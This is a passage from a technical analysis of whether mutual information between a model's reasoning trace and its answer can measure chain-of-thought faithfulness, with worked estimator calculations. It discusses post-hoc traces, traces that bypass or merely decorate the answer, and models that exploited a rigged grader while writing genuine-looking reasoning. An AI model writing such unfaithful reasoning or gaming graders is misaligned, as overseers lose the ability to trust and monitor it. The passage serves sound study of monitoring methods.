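where z_<t stands for the tokens before z_t. Each term is the average drop in uncertainty about the next token when the answer is in view, which is what trajectory anchoring samples. With exact probabilities from a single joint distribution, the average of these terms multiplied by the length of the trace would equal I(O;Z|X). The two kinds of anchoring can differ in practice because a language model's predictions with and without the answer needn't fit into one such distribution. The exact quantity is the same whether the trace determined the answer or the answer determined the trace. In ordinary use the order of writing settles the direction, but here the answer came first and the number alone wouldn't reveal it.

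Telling the model to conceal the answer did little to remove the imprint. Peng and colleagues report these results on a scale where traces written from the question alone score about 0 and the middle of the four methods scores about 50:

| Instruction to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
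| The same, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first, then follow it | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to conceal the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words and increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop. The evidence for this comparison is weak, since trajectory anchoring in a second model, Qwen3-8B, rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. Probabilistic anchoring changed little, which is more useful here because it means that label leakage was only part of the imprint, and that a trace can remain informative about a known answer even when its wording reveals less of that answer.

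Traces that carried more information about their answers weren't better for training a model to reason, either. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before this training. It scored 33.3% after training on traces from the plain instruction and 40.0% after training on the outline-first traces, which carried less information about their answers. The training data contained little mathematics of this kind, which probably explains much of the fall from 70.0% but not the difference between the two methods.

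A gradual rise in a model's confidence over the trace does not show that it worked the answer out, because a justification can also build gradually towards its conclusion. A model that knew the answer all along might be expected to reveal it early, but when Peng and colleagues cut the answer-guided traces short, the first quarter supplied only 10% of the final gain in predicting the answer, the first half 39% and the first three quarters 78%.

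Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tested a detector called Answer Tracing, which follows the probability of the answer through a reasoning trace and treats a rise as a sign that the trace is faithful. Two experts labeled more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, and attributed about 42% of the unfaithful ones to post-hoc reasoning. Answer Tracing's F1 score, which combines how many unfaithful traces a detector catches with how many of the traces it flags are unfaithful, ranged from 30.8 to 76.2 out of 100 across two models and four sets of questions. Random guessing scored between 34.8 and 46.8. On the logic questions, Answer Tracing agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance. A language model that judged the whole trace scored between 64.6 and 79.2 on the same material.

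These results are only indirect evidence about I(O;Z|X), because Answer Tracing follows a single trace and doesn't compare it with others for the same prompt. The benchmark's Information Gain detector measures a different quantity, how much the question helps predict the trace. The experts had to rely on visible signs, such as a trace that mentioned only the considerations in favor of its answer. This gives an advantage to a judge that also reads the text. Both the experts and the judge would probably have accepted a fluent justification with no such signs as faithful.

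### A low value as a warning

Defenders of the measure do best to give up the claim that a high value shows real reasoning. Anwar and colleagues call a positive I(O;Z|X) necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. On this view, a high value does not establish that a trace is faithful, but a low one is a warning that the trace has little connection to the answer. The measure can still be useful if it misses some unfaithful traces, as long as it rarely flags faithful ones.

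The reply is strongest for the bypasser, whose answers vary by 0.72 bits while its traces account for none of the variation. A developer who saw both numbers would know that the reasoning has no bearing on which answer the model gives, however convincing it sounds. The decorator's zero is also a fair warning, since its trace only gives the appearance of reasoning.

The calculator also scores zero, which triggers the same warning even though nothing is wrong. Anwar and colleagues could reply that even this zero is correct for their purpose, because their ideal prompt-only monitor can already predict the model's answer. But a real developer may not know the answer in advance, and the zero is a false warning about faithfulness.

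Such false alarms should become more common as models improve. The calculator's score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 bits as it made fewer errors, and the same would happen on any question that a model learns to solve reliably by writing out its reasoning. Larger models can also answer more questions without writing out their reasoning. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could generally read the answers to MMLU questions from the activations earlier when the model was larger. I(O;Z|X) falls towards zero both when the reasoning becomes reliable and when the model no longer needs it, so a developer who tracked only this number across models couldn't tell which had happened.

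A low I(O;Z|X) is therefore a sound warning only when the model's answers to the same prompt vary, so anyone who reports it should also report H(O|X). If H(O|X) is well above zero, an I(O;Z|X) close to it means the trace explains most of the variation in answers, while an I(O;Z|X) near zero means the warning is sound. If both are near zero, the measure provides no evidence either way. Telling whether the model uses its trace to reach the answer or writes it to justify an answer it already has then takes another comparison, such as making the model answer without its trace.

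## Which baseline stands for the answer without the trace

I(O;Z|X) compares the model's answers after each trace with its answers across all the traces it would write for the same prompt. Many researchers instead compare the answers after a trace with those the model gives when it has to answer without one. Both comparisons could be described as measuring what the trace adds to the prompt, and people sometimes write the formula for one and measure the other.

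### Two formulas and the identity that links them

Each comparison measures how far the distribution of answers after a trace, p(O|x,z), diverges from a baseline. For I(O;Z|X), the baseline is the marginal answer distribution, which averages over the model's own traces:

I(O;Z|X) = average over x and z of D( p(O|x,z) ‖ p(O|x) )

The alternative is a no-trace baseline, p₀(O|x), which gives the probability of each answer when the model has to answer without a trace:

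no-trace score = average over x and z of D( p(O|x,z) ‖ p₀(O|x) )

KL-Nec, the necessity score from Jia and colleagues, is of this kind. It gets its baseline by blocking the answer's attention to the trace.

A simple identity connects the two scores. Let q(o|x) be any baseline that doesn't depend on the trace and gives some probability to every answer the model produces. For a single sample,

log [ p(o|x,z) / q(o|x) ] = log [ p(o|x,z) / p(o|x) ] + log [ p(o|x) / q(o|x) ]

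because p(o|x) cancels. Now average over the prompts, traces and answers that occur when the model runs normally. The left side becomes the average divergence from q, and the first term on the right becomes I(O;Z|X). The last term doesn't contain z, so its average depends only on how often each answer appears, which is p(o|x). That makes it a divergence too:

average D( p(O|x,z) ‖ q(O|x) ) = I(O;Z|X) + average D( p(O|x) ‖ q(O|x) )

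With p₀ as the baseline, the no-trace score is I(O;Z|X) plus the divergence of the marginal from p₀. Information theorists, including Yang, Collins and colleagues (2017) in *Beta-Beta Bounds*, call this identity the golden formula. The second term, which can be called the overall shift, measures how much the model's answers change as a whole when it is allowed to reason.

The overall shift can't be negative, so the no-trace score is never lower than I(O;Z|X). If the no-trace score is low, I(O;Z|X) must be low too, but when the score is high, I(O;Z|X) could be either high or low. The marginal is the baseline that minimizes the average divergence. *Variational Characterizations*, a set of notes on information theory, describes it as the center of gravity of the distributions.

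This holds only if the baseline is independent of the trace. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives a similar formula for a baseline that averages over a small sample of traces, including the one under test. With that baseline, the average divergence is too low instead of too high. If half of a model's traces lead to A and half to B, the true value is 0.69 nats. In samples of two traces, both lead to the same answer half the time, which makes the divergence zero, so the average is only 0.35 nats.

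### A calculation the model can't do in its head

Suppose a model always gets a calculation right with a trace, and 20% of the time without one. I(O;Z|X) is zero, because the answer never varies. The no-trace baseline gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, so

no-trace score = log (1/0.2) = log 5 = 1.61 nats

All of this is overall shift. The table gives the same breakdown, in nats, for other cases. The last row is calculated from Claude Opus 4.5's results on four-digit multiplication with and without counting to 100, under the simplifying assumptions that every problem was equally hard and that each answer is scored only as right or wrong.

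| Case | I(O;Z\|X) | Overall shift | No-trace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right with a trace, 20% without | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Always right with or without a trace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace settles an answer that is 50/50 with or without reasoning | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trace always leads to a wrong answer that has 10% probability without it | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The same counting sequence every time, accuracy up from 71.8% to 81.8% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

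The first two rows show that the no-trace score distinguishes a model that needs its chain of thought from a model that writes one without using it, even when neither model's answers ever vary.

Real models have gaps as large as the one in the first row. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B correctly answered 90% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with a trace and 17% without. They turned off random sampling, so I(O;Z|X) would have been zero.

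An accuracy gap doesn't determine the no-trace score. Suppose a model is always right with a trace and about 20% accurate without one. If it gives the right answer to each question 20% of the time, the score is 1.61 nats. If it always answers a fifth of the questions correctly and has a 1% chance on each of the others, the score is 0.8 × log 100 = 3.68 nats.

Anwar and colleagues also used a no-trace comparison to test whether a model needed its reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 100 hard mathematics questions either directly or after a trace. With one attempt per question, it got 5% right without a trace and 7% with one. With four attempts, it got at least one right answer on 16% of questions without a trace and 34% with one. They conclude that the model needs its trace on this task. The four-attempt result is evidence for this, but the figures are noisy, since the chance of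 at least one success in four attempts can't be more than four times the chance in one, and 34% is more than four times 7%. On basic programming problems, writing a trace raised the model's one-attempt accuracy only from 68.4% to 69.4%.

### Different quantities under one name

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the formula for I(O;Z|X), but describe H(O|X) as the uncertainty when the model has only the problem description. Their experiments compare pass rates with and without reasoning. Structured reasoning raised the pass rate by 5% to 12% on average, while asking the model to think step by step sometimes lowered it. They suggest that bad reasoning may increase uncertainty about the code. Reasoning can increase uncertainty relative to direct generation, the baseline in their experiments, but not on average relative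 to the marginal, because I(O;Z|X) is never negative.

A training method called *RLP* (2025) has a model write a thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. Its "information-gain" reward is

log p(next token | text, thought) − log p₀(next token | text)

where p₀ is a "no-think" baseline. The target here is the token that actually comes next in the text, not one the model goes on to choose, and this reverses the effect of variation between thoughts. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the no-think baseline gives the true one a probability of 20%. If half the thoughts raise this to 90% and half lower it to 10%, the average reward is 0.41 nats. If every thought raises it to 50%, the average reward is 0.92 nats. For tokens that the model draws itself, I(O;Z|X) would be 0.37 nats in the first case and zero in the second. Training on one of these scores could therefore lower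 the other.

The choice of baseline also matters in related work on search. *IG-Search* (2026) scores retrieved documents by how much more they raise the probability of the correct answer than random documents do. The paper states that this score "is not a Shannon information gain". In its tests, an empty baseline performed worst, mainly on questions that required several steps. This result concerns documents rather than traces, but it is some evidence that leaving the space empty is a poor way to represent a lack of useful content.

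### What counts as having no trace

It can be hard to make a model stop reasoning. Qwen3 models have a mode that supplies an empty thinking block, so that the model goes straight to its response, but a baseline that used this mode would still contain a good deal of reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 2,700 tokens in this mode on AIME mathematics problems. It solved 17% of them, compared with 74% in its thinking mode.

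The researchers then trained the model in the mode without thinking. Accuracy rose to 43%, the average response grew to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. When the researchers replaced a small part of the model's activations that distinguished the two modes with the original model's values, 75% of the improvement disappeared. This suggests that much of the improvement came from reactivating the thinking mode. Training had narrowed the accuracy gap between the mode without thinking and the original thinking mode from 57 to 31 percentage points, although the original traces had not changed. A developer who used the empty block as the baseline could mistake the smaller gap for a loss of faithfulness.

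Forcing an immediate answer avoids this problem but gives the model an input that may have been rare in its training. In tests by Swaroop and colleagues, Qwen3-8B without a trace answered only 40% of StrategyQA's true-or-false questions correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Lack of reasoning alone shouldn't push accuracy below chance, so the model may have had trouble with the format.

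They saw a similar problem when they altered traces. For each reasoning step, they substituted an irrelevant fact, had the model continue, and measured how far the log probability of its original answer fell. When choosing training data, they discarded cases where it fell by more than 8 nats, because the altered traces were typically incoherent. A fall of 8 nats makes the answer about 3,000 times less likely, which anyone who hadn't read the text would take as a sign of very strong dependence on the step.

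The no-trace score also includes any benefit from extra computation, as in the counting example, unless the baseline uses filler of the same length. A high score doesn't mean the trace helped. In the fourth row of the table, the trace always misled the model, yet the score was the highest.

Even a real gain in accuracy is poor evidence of faithfulness. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined whether nine models' traces reached an answer at the same time as the models seemed to settle on it internally. The timing matched on 61.9% of steps on average, and tended to match less in the settings where reasoning helped most. A trace can be necessary for the right answer and still include deliberation that comes after the model has settled on it.

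### A test on two models

Jia and colleagues checked their scores against a separate sign of faithfulness. They added hints to GPQA questions, kept the examples where the hint changed the model's answer, and had four language models judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so a good score should rank Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

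The entropy score and both gradient scores ranked the models correctly. KL-Nec ranked them the wrong way round because removing the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less. The difference was statistically significant, so it probably wasn't due to the choice of examples.

But significance across examples shows only that two models differ on a score, not that the score tracks faithfulness. The models also differ in size and training, and any of the scores could reflect those differences instead. A score that ranked models at random would get a pair right half the time. The two gradient scores are shares of the same total, so when one ranks the pair correctly the other usually will too, and their agreement counts for little more than one success. The entropy score brings the total to about two successes, which would happen by luck one time in four. Ranking five models correctly by luck would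 happen one time in 120.

A single wrong ranking is more informative, because it is a counterexample to the claim that KL-Nec always follows faithfulness. But the test compared a measure of dependence on the trace with a measure of whether the trace discloses the hint, and either can occur without the other. The hint stays in the prompt when the trace is blocked, so Qwen3-8B might have followed the hint without needing a trace that disclosed it. Suppose each model is certain of the hinted answer after its trace. A model that gives this answer 90% of the time without the trace scores 0.11 nats, and one that gives it 25% of the time scores 1.39. KL-Nec would then correctly rank the models by how much they depended on their traces. Jia and colleagues don't establish whether this happened, so the result is a good reason not to use KL-Nec as a measure of disclosure and a weaker reason to doubt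 it as a measure of dependence.

Another version, for models whose weights are unavailable, has a second model read the prompt and trace and predict the answer. This version has a more basic flaw, because its score measures how much the second model relies on the trace. The score will be low if the second model can solve the problem from the prompt, even if the first model needed its trace, and it can be high if the second model relies on the trace, even if that trace is a post-hoc explanation.

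### When the answer is nearly certain

KL scores have another weakness when a model is very confident. Jia and colleagues found it in KL-DE, their completeness score, which blocks the answer's attention to the prompt instead of the trace. For a model they had trained to repair code, they plotted KL-DE against the entropy of the model's answer with no attention blocked. KL-DE varied strongly with this entropy, but not in a consistent direction. Grad-DE, the gradient score for the same property, varied much more smoothly. They conclude that large KL values can partly come from comparing two sharply peaked distributions rather than from the model bypassing the trace.

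The arithmetic shows why. For an answer distribution P and a baseline Q,

D(P‖Q) = −Σ_o P(o) log Q(o) − H(P)

so the entropy of the answer is part of the score. Take a question with four options and a baseline that gives each a 25% chance. If the model is certain of its answer in normal use, the divergence is 1.39 nats. If it gives one option 70% and the others 10% each, the divergence is 0.45 nats. The baseline is the same in both cases, and the score is three times as high for the confident model.

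When the model is certain, the entropy is zero and the divergence depends only on the baseline's probability for the chosen answer. A probability of 1% gives 4.6 nats, and 0.01% gives 9.2. The model would almost never give that answer without the trace in either case, but the score doubles. Small errors in how the network handles a blocked input can therefore produce large differences in the score.

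This arithmetic also applies to KL-Nec, although Jia and colleagues demonstrated the problem only for KL-DE. As answers become certain, I(O;Z|X) falls to zero whether or not the trace matters, while a no-trace score can become arbitrarily large. The gradient scores are probably steadier because each is a share of a total, so the overall size of the gradients cancels out. For the same reason, they don't show whether that total is large enough to matter.

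### Scoring only the correct answers

Researchers sometimes calculate faithfulness only for questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how this changes the result. Let s be the score for a sample, and let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The average score among correct answers is E[sC] / P(C=1), where E means the average over all samples. Subtracting the overall average, E[s], gives

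difference = Cov(s,C) / P(C=1)

The covariance Cov(s,C) is positive if correct answers tend to score higher. Selection has no effect if the score is unrelated to correctness or if every answer is correct.

Pan and Pan tested this on arithmetic problems with several linked steps by changing an intermediate value in each problem and checking whether the model reached the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 did so on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. Three other models also had higher rates on the problems they had originally answered correctly, by 1.6 to 6.0 points, though only one of those differences was statistically significant. The number of operations in a problem accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's difference, so part of it may arise because easy problems are easy in both versions. Pan and Pan also show mathematically that scoring models only on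 problems they originally answered correctly could reverse the ranking of two models, but they didn't observe a reversal.

Their experiment didn't use a KL score, but the formula holds for any score. The earlier model, which answers A 60% of the time and gives the answer its trace favors 90% of the time, has an average score of 0.502 bits. Averaged over correct answers only, its score is 0.387 bits if A is correct and 0.675 bits if B is correct. The model behaves identically in both cases, so this difference comes only from which answer is marked correct.

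Other kinds of selection affect a no-trace score more directly. Pan and Pan note that Tutek and colleagues compared methods only on questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace. That restriction may suit a test of what the model knows, but in a no-trace score it would exclude most cases where reasoning changed the answer. In the calculation example, it would discard 80% of the samples and keep only those where the model happened to get the product right without a trace.

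*InfoMem* (2026) trains models to keep useful notes while reading long texts. Its reward compares the probability of the correct answer given the notes with the probability given an empty baseline, but only for runs that ended in the correct answer. This reward is reasonable for training better notes, but as a measurement it would leave out the runs in which the notes led the model to a wrong answer.

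Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace whenever possible. This is easier with I(O;Z|X) and the no-trace score than with their own test, because those two measures compare a model's answers with its own answers under other conditions and need no answer key.

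## Whether it can be estimated for long text

The no-trace baseline takes little compute, since the model only scores an answer once without a trace. Computing I(O;Z|X) requires the marginal answer distribution, which is an average over every trace the model might write. There are too many possible traces of hundreds of tokens to list, so the average has to be estimated from a sample.

### Why counting fails

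Running the model many times, counting how often each answer follows each trace, and putting the frequencies into the definition fails for long text because almost every trace appears only once. A trace that appears once is paired with only one answer, so if every trace is unique, the counted value of H(O|X,Z) is zero and the estimate equals H(O|X), whatever the traces contain. In the earlier example where a model answered A 60% of the time regardless of its trace, counting would give 0.673 nats, although the true value is zero.

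Collecting more samples helps only once traces start to repeat. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, work out how many samples it takes just to tell a mutual information of zero from one of at least ε. For a single prompt with d_Z possible traces and a smaller number d_O of possible answers, the number grows in proportion to the smaller of

d_Z^(3/4) · d_O^(1/4) / ε  and  d_Z^(2/3) · d_O^(1/3) / ε^(4/3)

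apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens with only two plausible choices for each, the answer is yes or no, and ε is 0.1 nats. There are 2^100 possible traces, and the formula gives about 3 × 10^21 samples. This is the requirement for the hardest distributions, and for a method that knows nothing about the traces except which ones are identical.

### What the model's probabilities change

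Anyone who can run the model knows much more than that. They can paste in a prompt, a trace and an answer, and read off the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. Multiplying these gives p(o|x,z) exactly, in one pass and without generating any text. So in the score for a single sample,

log p(o|x,z) − log p(o|x)

only the second term needs estimating. It is the log of an average over traces, and a sample of traces can approximate that average even if no trace ever repeats.

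Anwar and colleagues sample a group of K traces for the same prompt, each with its own answer, and score every answer under all K traces. The estimate for run i is

log p(o_i|x,z_i) − log [ (1/K) Σ_k p(o_i|x,z_k) ]

They use groups of 16, which their training method generates anyway.

The calculation for K = 4 uses the earlier model, which answers A in 60% of samples and gives the answer its trace favors 90% of the time. Suppose three of the four traces favor A, and the third run gives the answer its trace does not favor.

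| Run | Trace leans towards | Answer | Probability of that answer after traces 1 to 4 | Average | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | log(0.9/0.7) = 0.251 |
| 2 | A | A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | log(0.9/0.7) = 0.251 |
| 3 | A | B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3 | log(0.1/0.3) = −1.099 |
| 4 | B | B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3 | log(0.9/0.3) = 1.099 |

The average for this group is 0.126 nats, while the true value is 0.348. Part of the gap is due to chance, because one run in four gave an answer that went against its trace, instead of the expected one in ten. Over many groups of four, the average would be 0.264, which is still too low. With groups of 16, it would be 0.328.

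Anwar and colleagues describe the estimator as having high bias but low variance, with the variance falling in proportion to 1/K. This applies to the average over a group, but the scores of individual runs still vary however large the group is, because the model's answer sometimes contradicts its trace.

### Why the estimate is too low and cannot exceed log K

The score also measures performance in a guessing game. Show a player the K traces and one of the answers, and ask which trace the answer came from. If all the traces are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the correct trace a probability of

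p(o_i|x,z_i) / Σ_k p(o_i|x,z_k)

The score is the log of this probability plus log K, which measures how much better the player does than if it gave each of the K options equal probability. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the score can't exceed log K, which is 1.39 nats for groups of four and 2.77 nats for groups of 16.

This game is the basis of InfoNCE, a popular method for estimating mutual information that usually trains a neural network to play it. Anwar and colleagues show that, for a fixed prompt, their estimator is InfoNCE with the model's own probabilities in place of a trained network. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, these probabilities are the best possible basis for playing the game. The paper also proves that, on average, the InfoNCE estimate never exceeds the true mutual information.

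One can also find exactly how much the estimate falls short. Fix the K traces and let m be the average of their answer distributions:

m(o) = (1/K) Σ_k p(o|x,z_k)

Averaged over the answers that might follow, the group's score is

(1/K) Σ_i D( p(O|x,z_i) ‖ m )

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the K distributions, a standard measure of how much a set of distributions differ from one another. Applying the golden formula from the previous section to the K traces gives

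(1/K) Σ_i D( p(O|x,z_i) ‖ p(O|x) ) = Jensen–Shannon divergence + D( m ‖ p(O|x) )

Over many groups, the left side averages to the true mutual information for the prompt. The shortfall is therefore the average of D(m‖p(O|x)), the divergence between the sample's answer distribution and the marginal. This average is at most about (number of possible answers − 1)/(2K), or 0.09 nats for a question with four options and a group of 16.

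### Negative averages on BigMath

A Jensen–Shannon divergence is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. A single score or the average over a small group can be negative, but the average over many groups can't be if the answers were sampled from the same probabilities used to score them.

Yet Anwar and colleagues report negative averages for BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which they rigged the grader to accept any negative number. The average was −0.116 nats for models trained only to satisfy this grader, and −0.160 for models also rewarded for traces that a monitor judged honest. Each average covers the last 100 steps of three training runs. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.02, so the negative values are unlikely to be due to chance.

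They divide each score by the length of the answer in tokens, which gives short answers more weight. This can't explain the sign either. For every individual answer o,

Σ_i p(o|x,z_i) log [ p(o|x,z_i) / m(o) ] ≥ 0

because t log t is a convex function. Each answer contributes a non-negative amount on average, so changing the weights of the answers can't make the total negative.

The most likely explanation is that the probabilities used for scoring differed from those that generated the answers. One possible cause is temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Anwar and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 1.2, which flattens the model's probabilities, but give no temperature for scoring. If they scored at the usual value of 1, the answers were more random than the scoring probabilities implied.

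A temperature of 1.2 looks too mild to explain the result alone, though. Suppose half of a model's traces favor A by 90% to 10% and half favor B by the same margin. Sampling at 1.2 changes the split to 86% and 14%, and the average score falls from 0.368 to 0.284 nats. The average can become negative when probability is spread over very many unlikely tokens. If half of the traces give the main answer a probability of 50% and half give it 90%, with the remainder spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, the average score at 1.2 is −0.025 nats, but most of the sampled answers then come from those other tokens.

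A larger mismatch could have come from the software. Anwar and colleagues generated text on one server and computed probabilities on another, and they updated the model four times for each batch of samples. If the scoring copy had older weights or different settings, its probabilities would have been out of date. Suppose training taught a model to answer A 60% of the time whichever answer its trace favored, while the scoring copy still assigned 90% probability to the answer the trace favored. The average score would be −0.476 nats. This would fit the results, since the clearly negative averages come from models that exploited the grader on 97% to 99% of problems, often after reasoning that looked genuine. But a delay of a few updates should matter little late in training, when behavior has mostly settled, so the copy would have had to be badly out of date to explain these averages.

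A negative average means that the scoring probabilities did worse than an even guess at matching answers to traces. InfoNCE is still a valid lower bound when the guesses are poor, but a bound of −0.116 is uninformative because conditional mutual information can't be negative. The BigMath figures therefore don't show how much information the traces carried or whether it fell during training.

The problem may also affect the models that didn't exploit the grader. The estimate averaged −0.011 nats for models rewarded only for correct answers, although 84% of their traces contained the complete final answer. Unless those models gave nearly the same answer every time, the true value should have been well above zero. Users of the estimator can test for this by scoring with the same weights, prompt and temperature that generated the answers, and checking that the long-run average isn't negative.

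### Bracketing the true value

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* also gives a version of the estimate that leaves the trace under test out of the average:

log p(o_i|x,z_i) − log [ (1/(K−1)) Σ_{k≠i} p(o_i|x,z_k) ]

This baseline doesn't depend on trace i, so by the golden formula the average score is at least as large as the true value. In the group of four above, the scores become 0.351, 0.351, −1.299 and 2.197, with an average of 0.400 nats. Over many groups, the two versions bracket the true value:

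| Group size | Group estimate | True value | Leave-one-out estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.264 | 0.348 | 0.494 |
| 16 | 0.328 | 0.348 | 0.370 |

The second estimate uses the same probabilities as the first, so reporting both takes almost no extra computation. A wide gap between them would suggest that the group was too small. The upper bound needs correct probabilities, while the lower bound does not. Either bound can miss the true value in a single group.

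### Long programs and multiple choice

The gap between the lower and upper estimates becomes very wide when the answers are long. Suppose a model writes programs of 300 tokens, and each token has a geometric mean probability of 0.9 after the program's own trace and 0.6 after any other trace. The whole program is then e^122 times as likely after its own trace as after any other. With a group of 16, the lower estimate reaches its maximum of 2.77 nats, while the upper estimate is 122 nats.

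No cleverer use of the samples would fully solve this. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. They require the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method will return at most

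2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is. A thousand samples can support a bound of about 19 nats, and a million about 33. A bound of 100 nats would take about 4 × 10^20 samples. As Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, put it, the sample size has to grow exponentially with the mutual information.

The 2 ln N comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday paradox. If a model chose evenly among only 200 programs, 16 runs would more likely than not produce 16 different ones. The entropy of that choice is 5.3 nats, and someone who had seen only the 16 programs couldn't rule out an entropy that low.

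This theorem covers methods that use only samples, whereas a developer can also compute p(o|x,z). McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for a closer case, in which someone knows the distribution P completely but has only N samples from Q. A guaranteed lower bound on D(P‖Q) then can't reliably exceed ln N. Even this result doesn't strictly apply, because each sampled trace comes with all its answer probabilities, so a developer knows somewhat more about the marginal. But the reasoning carries over. Traces that lead to the same answers as z might make up 1/N of the traces the model writes for x and still be missing from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time. If they exist, p(o|x) is at least p(o|x,z)/N, and no answer after z can score above ln N.

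These problems don't affect multiple-choice questions. With four options, I(O;Z|X) is at most 1.39 nats, well below the limit of 2.77 for a group of 16. The developer can also compute the probability of all four options after each trace, which gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence directly, so the estimate doesn't depend on which answers the model happened to sample.

For long programs, the ambiguity of a score at the low ceiling is a bigger problem than what the ceiling hides about the total. One distinctive variable name in a trace may be enough to match the trace to its program among 16. The trace would then score 2.77 nats, the same as one that spelled out the whole program, and neither score would show whether the trace revealed cheating. A developer who cares about one yes/no attribute can avoid this problem by estimating I(Y;Z|X), which is at most 0.69 nats.

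McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large mutual information by estimating two entropies separately and subtracting. In general the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both entropies are overestimated. For traces, H(O|X,Z) comes from the model's own probabilities, so only H(O|X) is overestimated and the difference is an upper bound. To estimate H(O|X), one would train a second model to predict the answer from the prompt alone. Its average surprise on new examples can't be below H(O|X), and a moderate sample is enough to measure it. The better the second model predicts, the closer the upper bound is to the true value.

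### Answer length and wording

Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by answer length to avoid rewarding long answers. The result is in nats per token, so one can no longer compare it with H(O|X) to see what share of the uncertainty the trace removes. Its maximum also falls as answers get longer. For a group of 16, the maximum is 2.77 nats divided by the length, or 0.055 nats per token for a 50-token program.

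On basic programming problems, the estimate averaged 0.030 for models trained with it as part of their reward. If every program had 50 tokens, this would be a little over half of the ceiling, and at about 92 tokens it would equal the ceiling. Without the lengths, a reader can't tell whether the estimate could have gone higher. Models are also hard to compare because the estimates for a distilled DeepSeek model were almost two orders of magnitude lower than those for the others. Publishing the total in nats, the average answer length and H(O|X) would make such figures much easier to interpret.

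Another problem is that the measure counts differences in wording as well as meaning. Suppose a model always answers one half, but writes "1/2" after traces that use fractions and "0.5" after traces that use decimals. If the two are equally common, I(O;Z|X) is 0.69 nats, all of it information about wording. For short answers, one can add up the probabilities of equivalent wordings before taking logs. Research on semantic entropy does something similar by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing. The same program can be written in too many ways to list, so for code it is more practical to classify programs by the attribute of interest.

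### Cost, and models that hide their probabilities

Scoring each of K answers under each of K traces takes K² calculations, or 256 for a group of 16. The software can reduce the computation by processing each trace once and reusing the result to score all the answers. Even so, Anwar and colleagues generally set aside one of the four GPUs in each experiment for these calculations.

Larger groups soon become impractical. Doubling the group size K quadruples the number of calculations but raises the ceiling by only 0.69 nats. A ceiling of 10 nats would need about 22,000 traces, and scoring every answer under every trace would take nearly 500 million calculations. For measurement alone, one can score a few answers against many traces, since the ceiling depends only on the number of traces in the average. Scoring 16 answers against 1,000 traces takes 16,000 calculations and gives a ceiling of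 6.9 nats.

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of text that a user supplies. If the service lets users supply a full trace and have the model continue from it, users can instead sample several answers after each trace and count how often each answer occurs. This works for short answers or yes/no attributes, but it brings back a mild form of the counting problem. With ten answers per trace and two possible outcomes, the estimate is too high by up to about 0.05 nats, and with only one answer per trace, the method doesn't work at all.

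Another option is to have a second, open model supply the probabilities. InfoNCE is a lower bound whatever probabilities are used, so the result is still valid on average if the traces are complete. But a low or negative result may only mean that the second model predicts the first poorly. Like usable information, the result depends on the model used to compute it. If the service shows only summaries of the traces, neither option measures I(O;Z|X).

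### The entropy of the trace as a substitute

Researchers often use a simpler statistic, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each point in the trace, to find the places where the reasoning could have gone differently. Because mutual information is symmetric, the total entropy of the trace is also an upper limit on I(O;Z|X), but a loose one, since a trace can vary in many ways that have nothing to do with the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, examine how much of the variation is in connecting words. They divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens, which are connectives such as "wait" and formatting, and content tokens, which are all the rest. If the next token is scaffold with probability s, its entropy is exactly

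H = h(s) + s · H_scaffold + (1−s) · H_content

where h(s) is the uncertainty about which kind comes next, and the other two entropies are the uncertainty within each kind.

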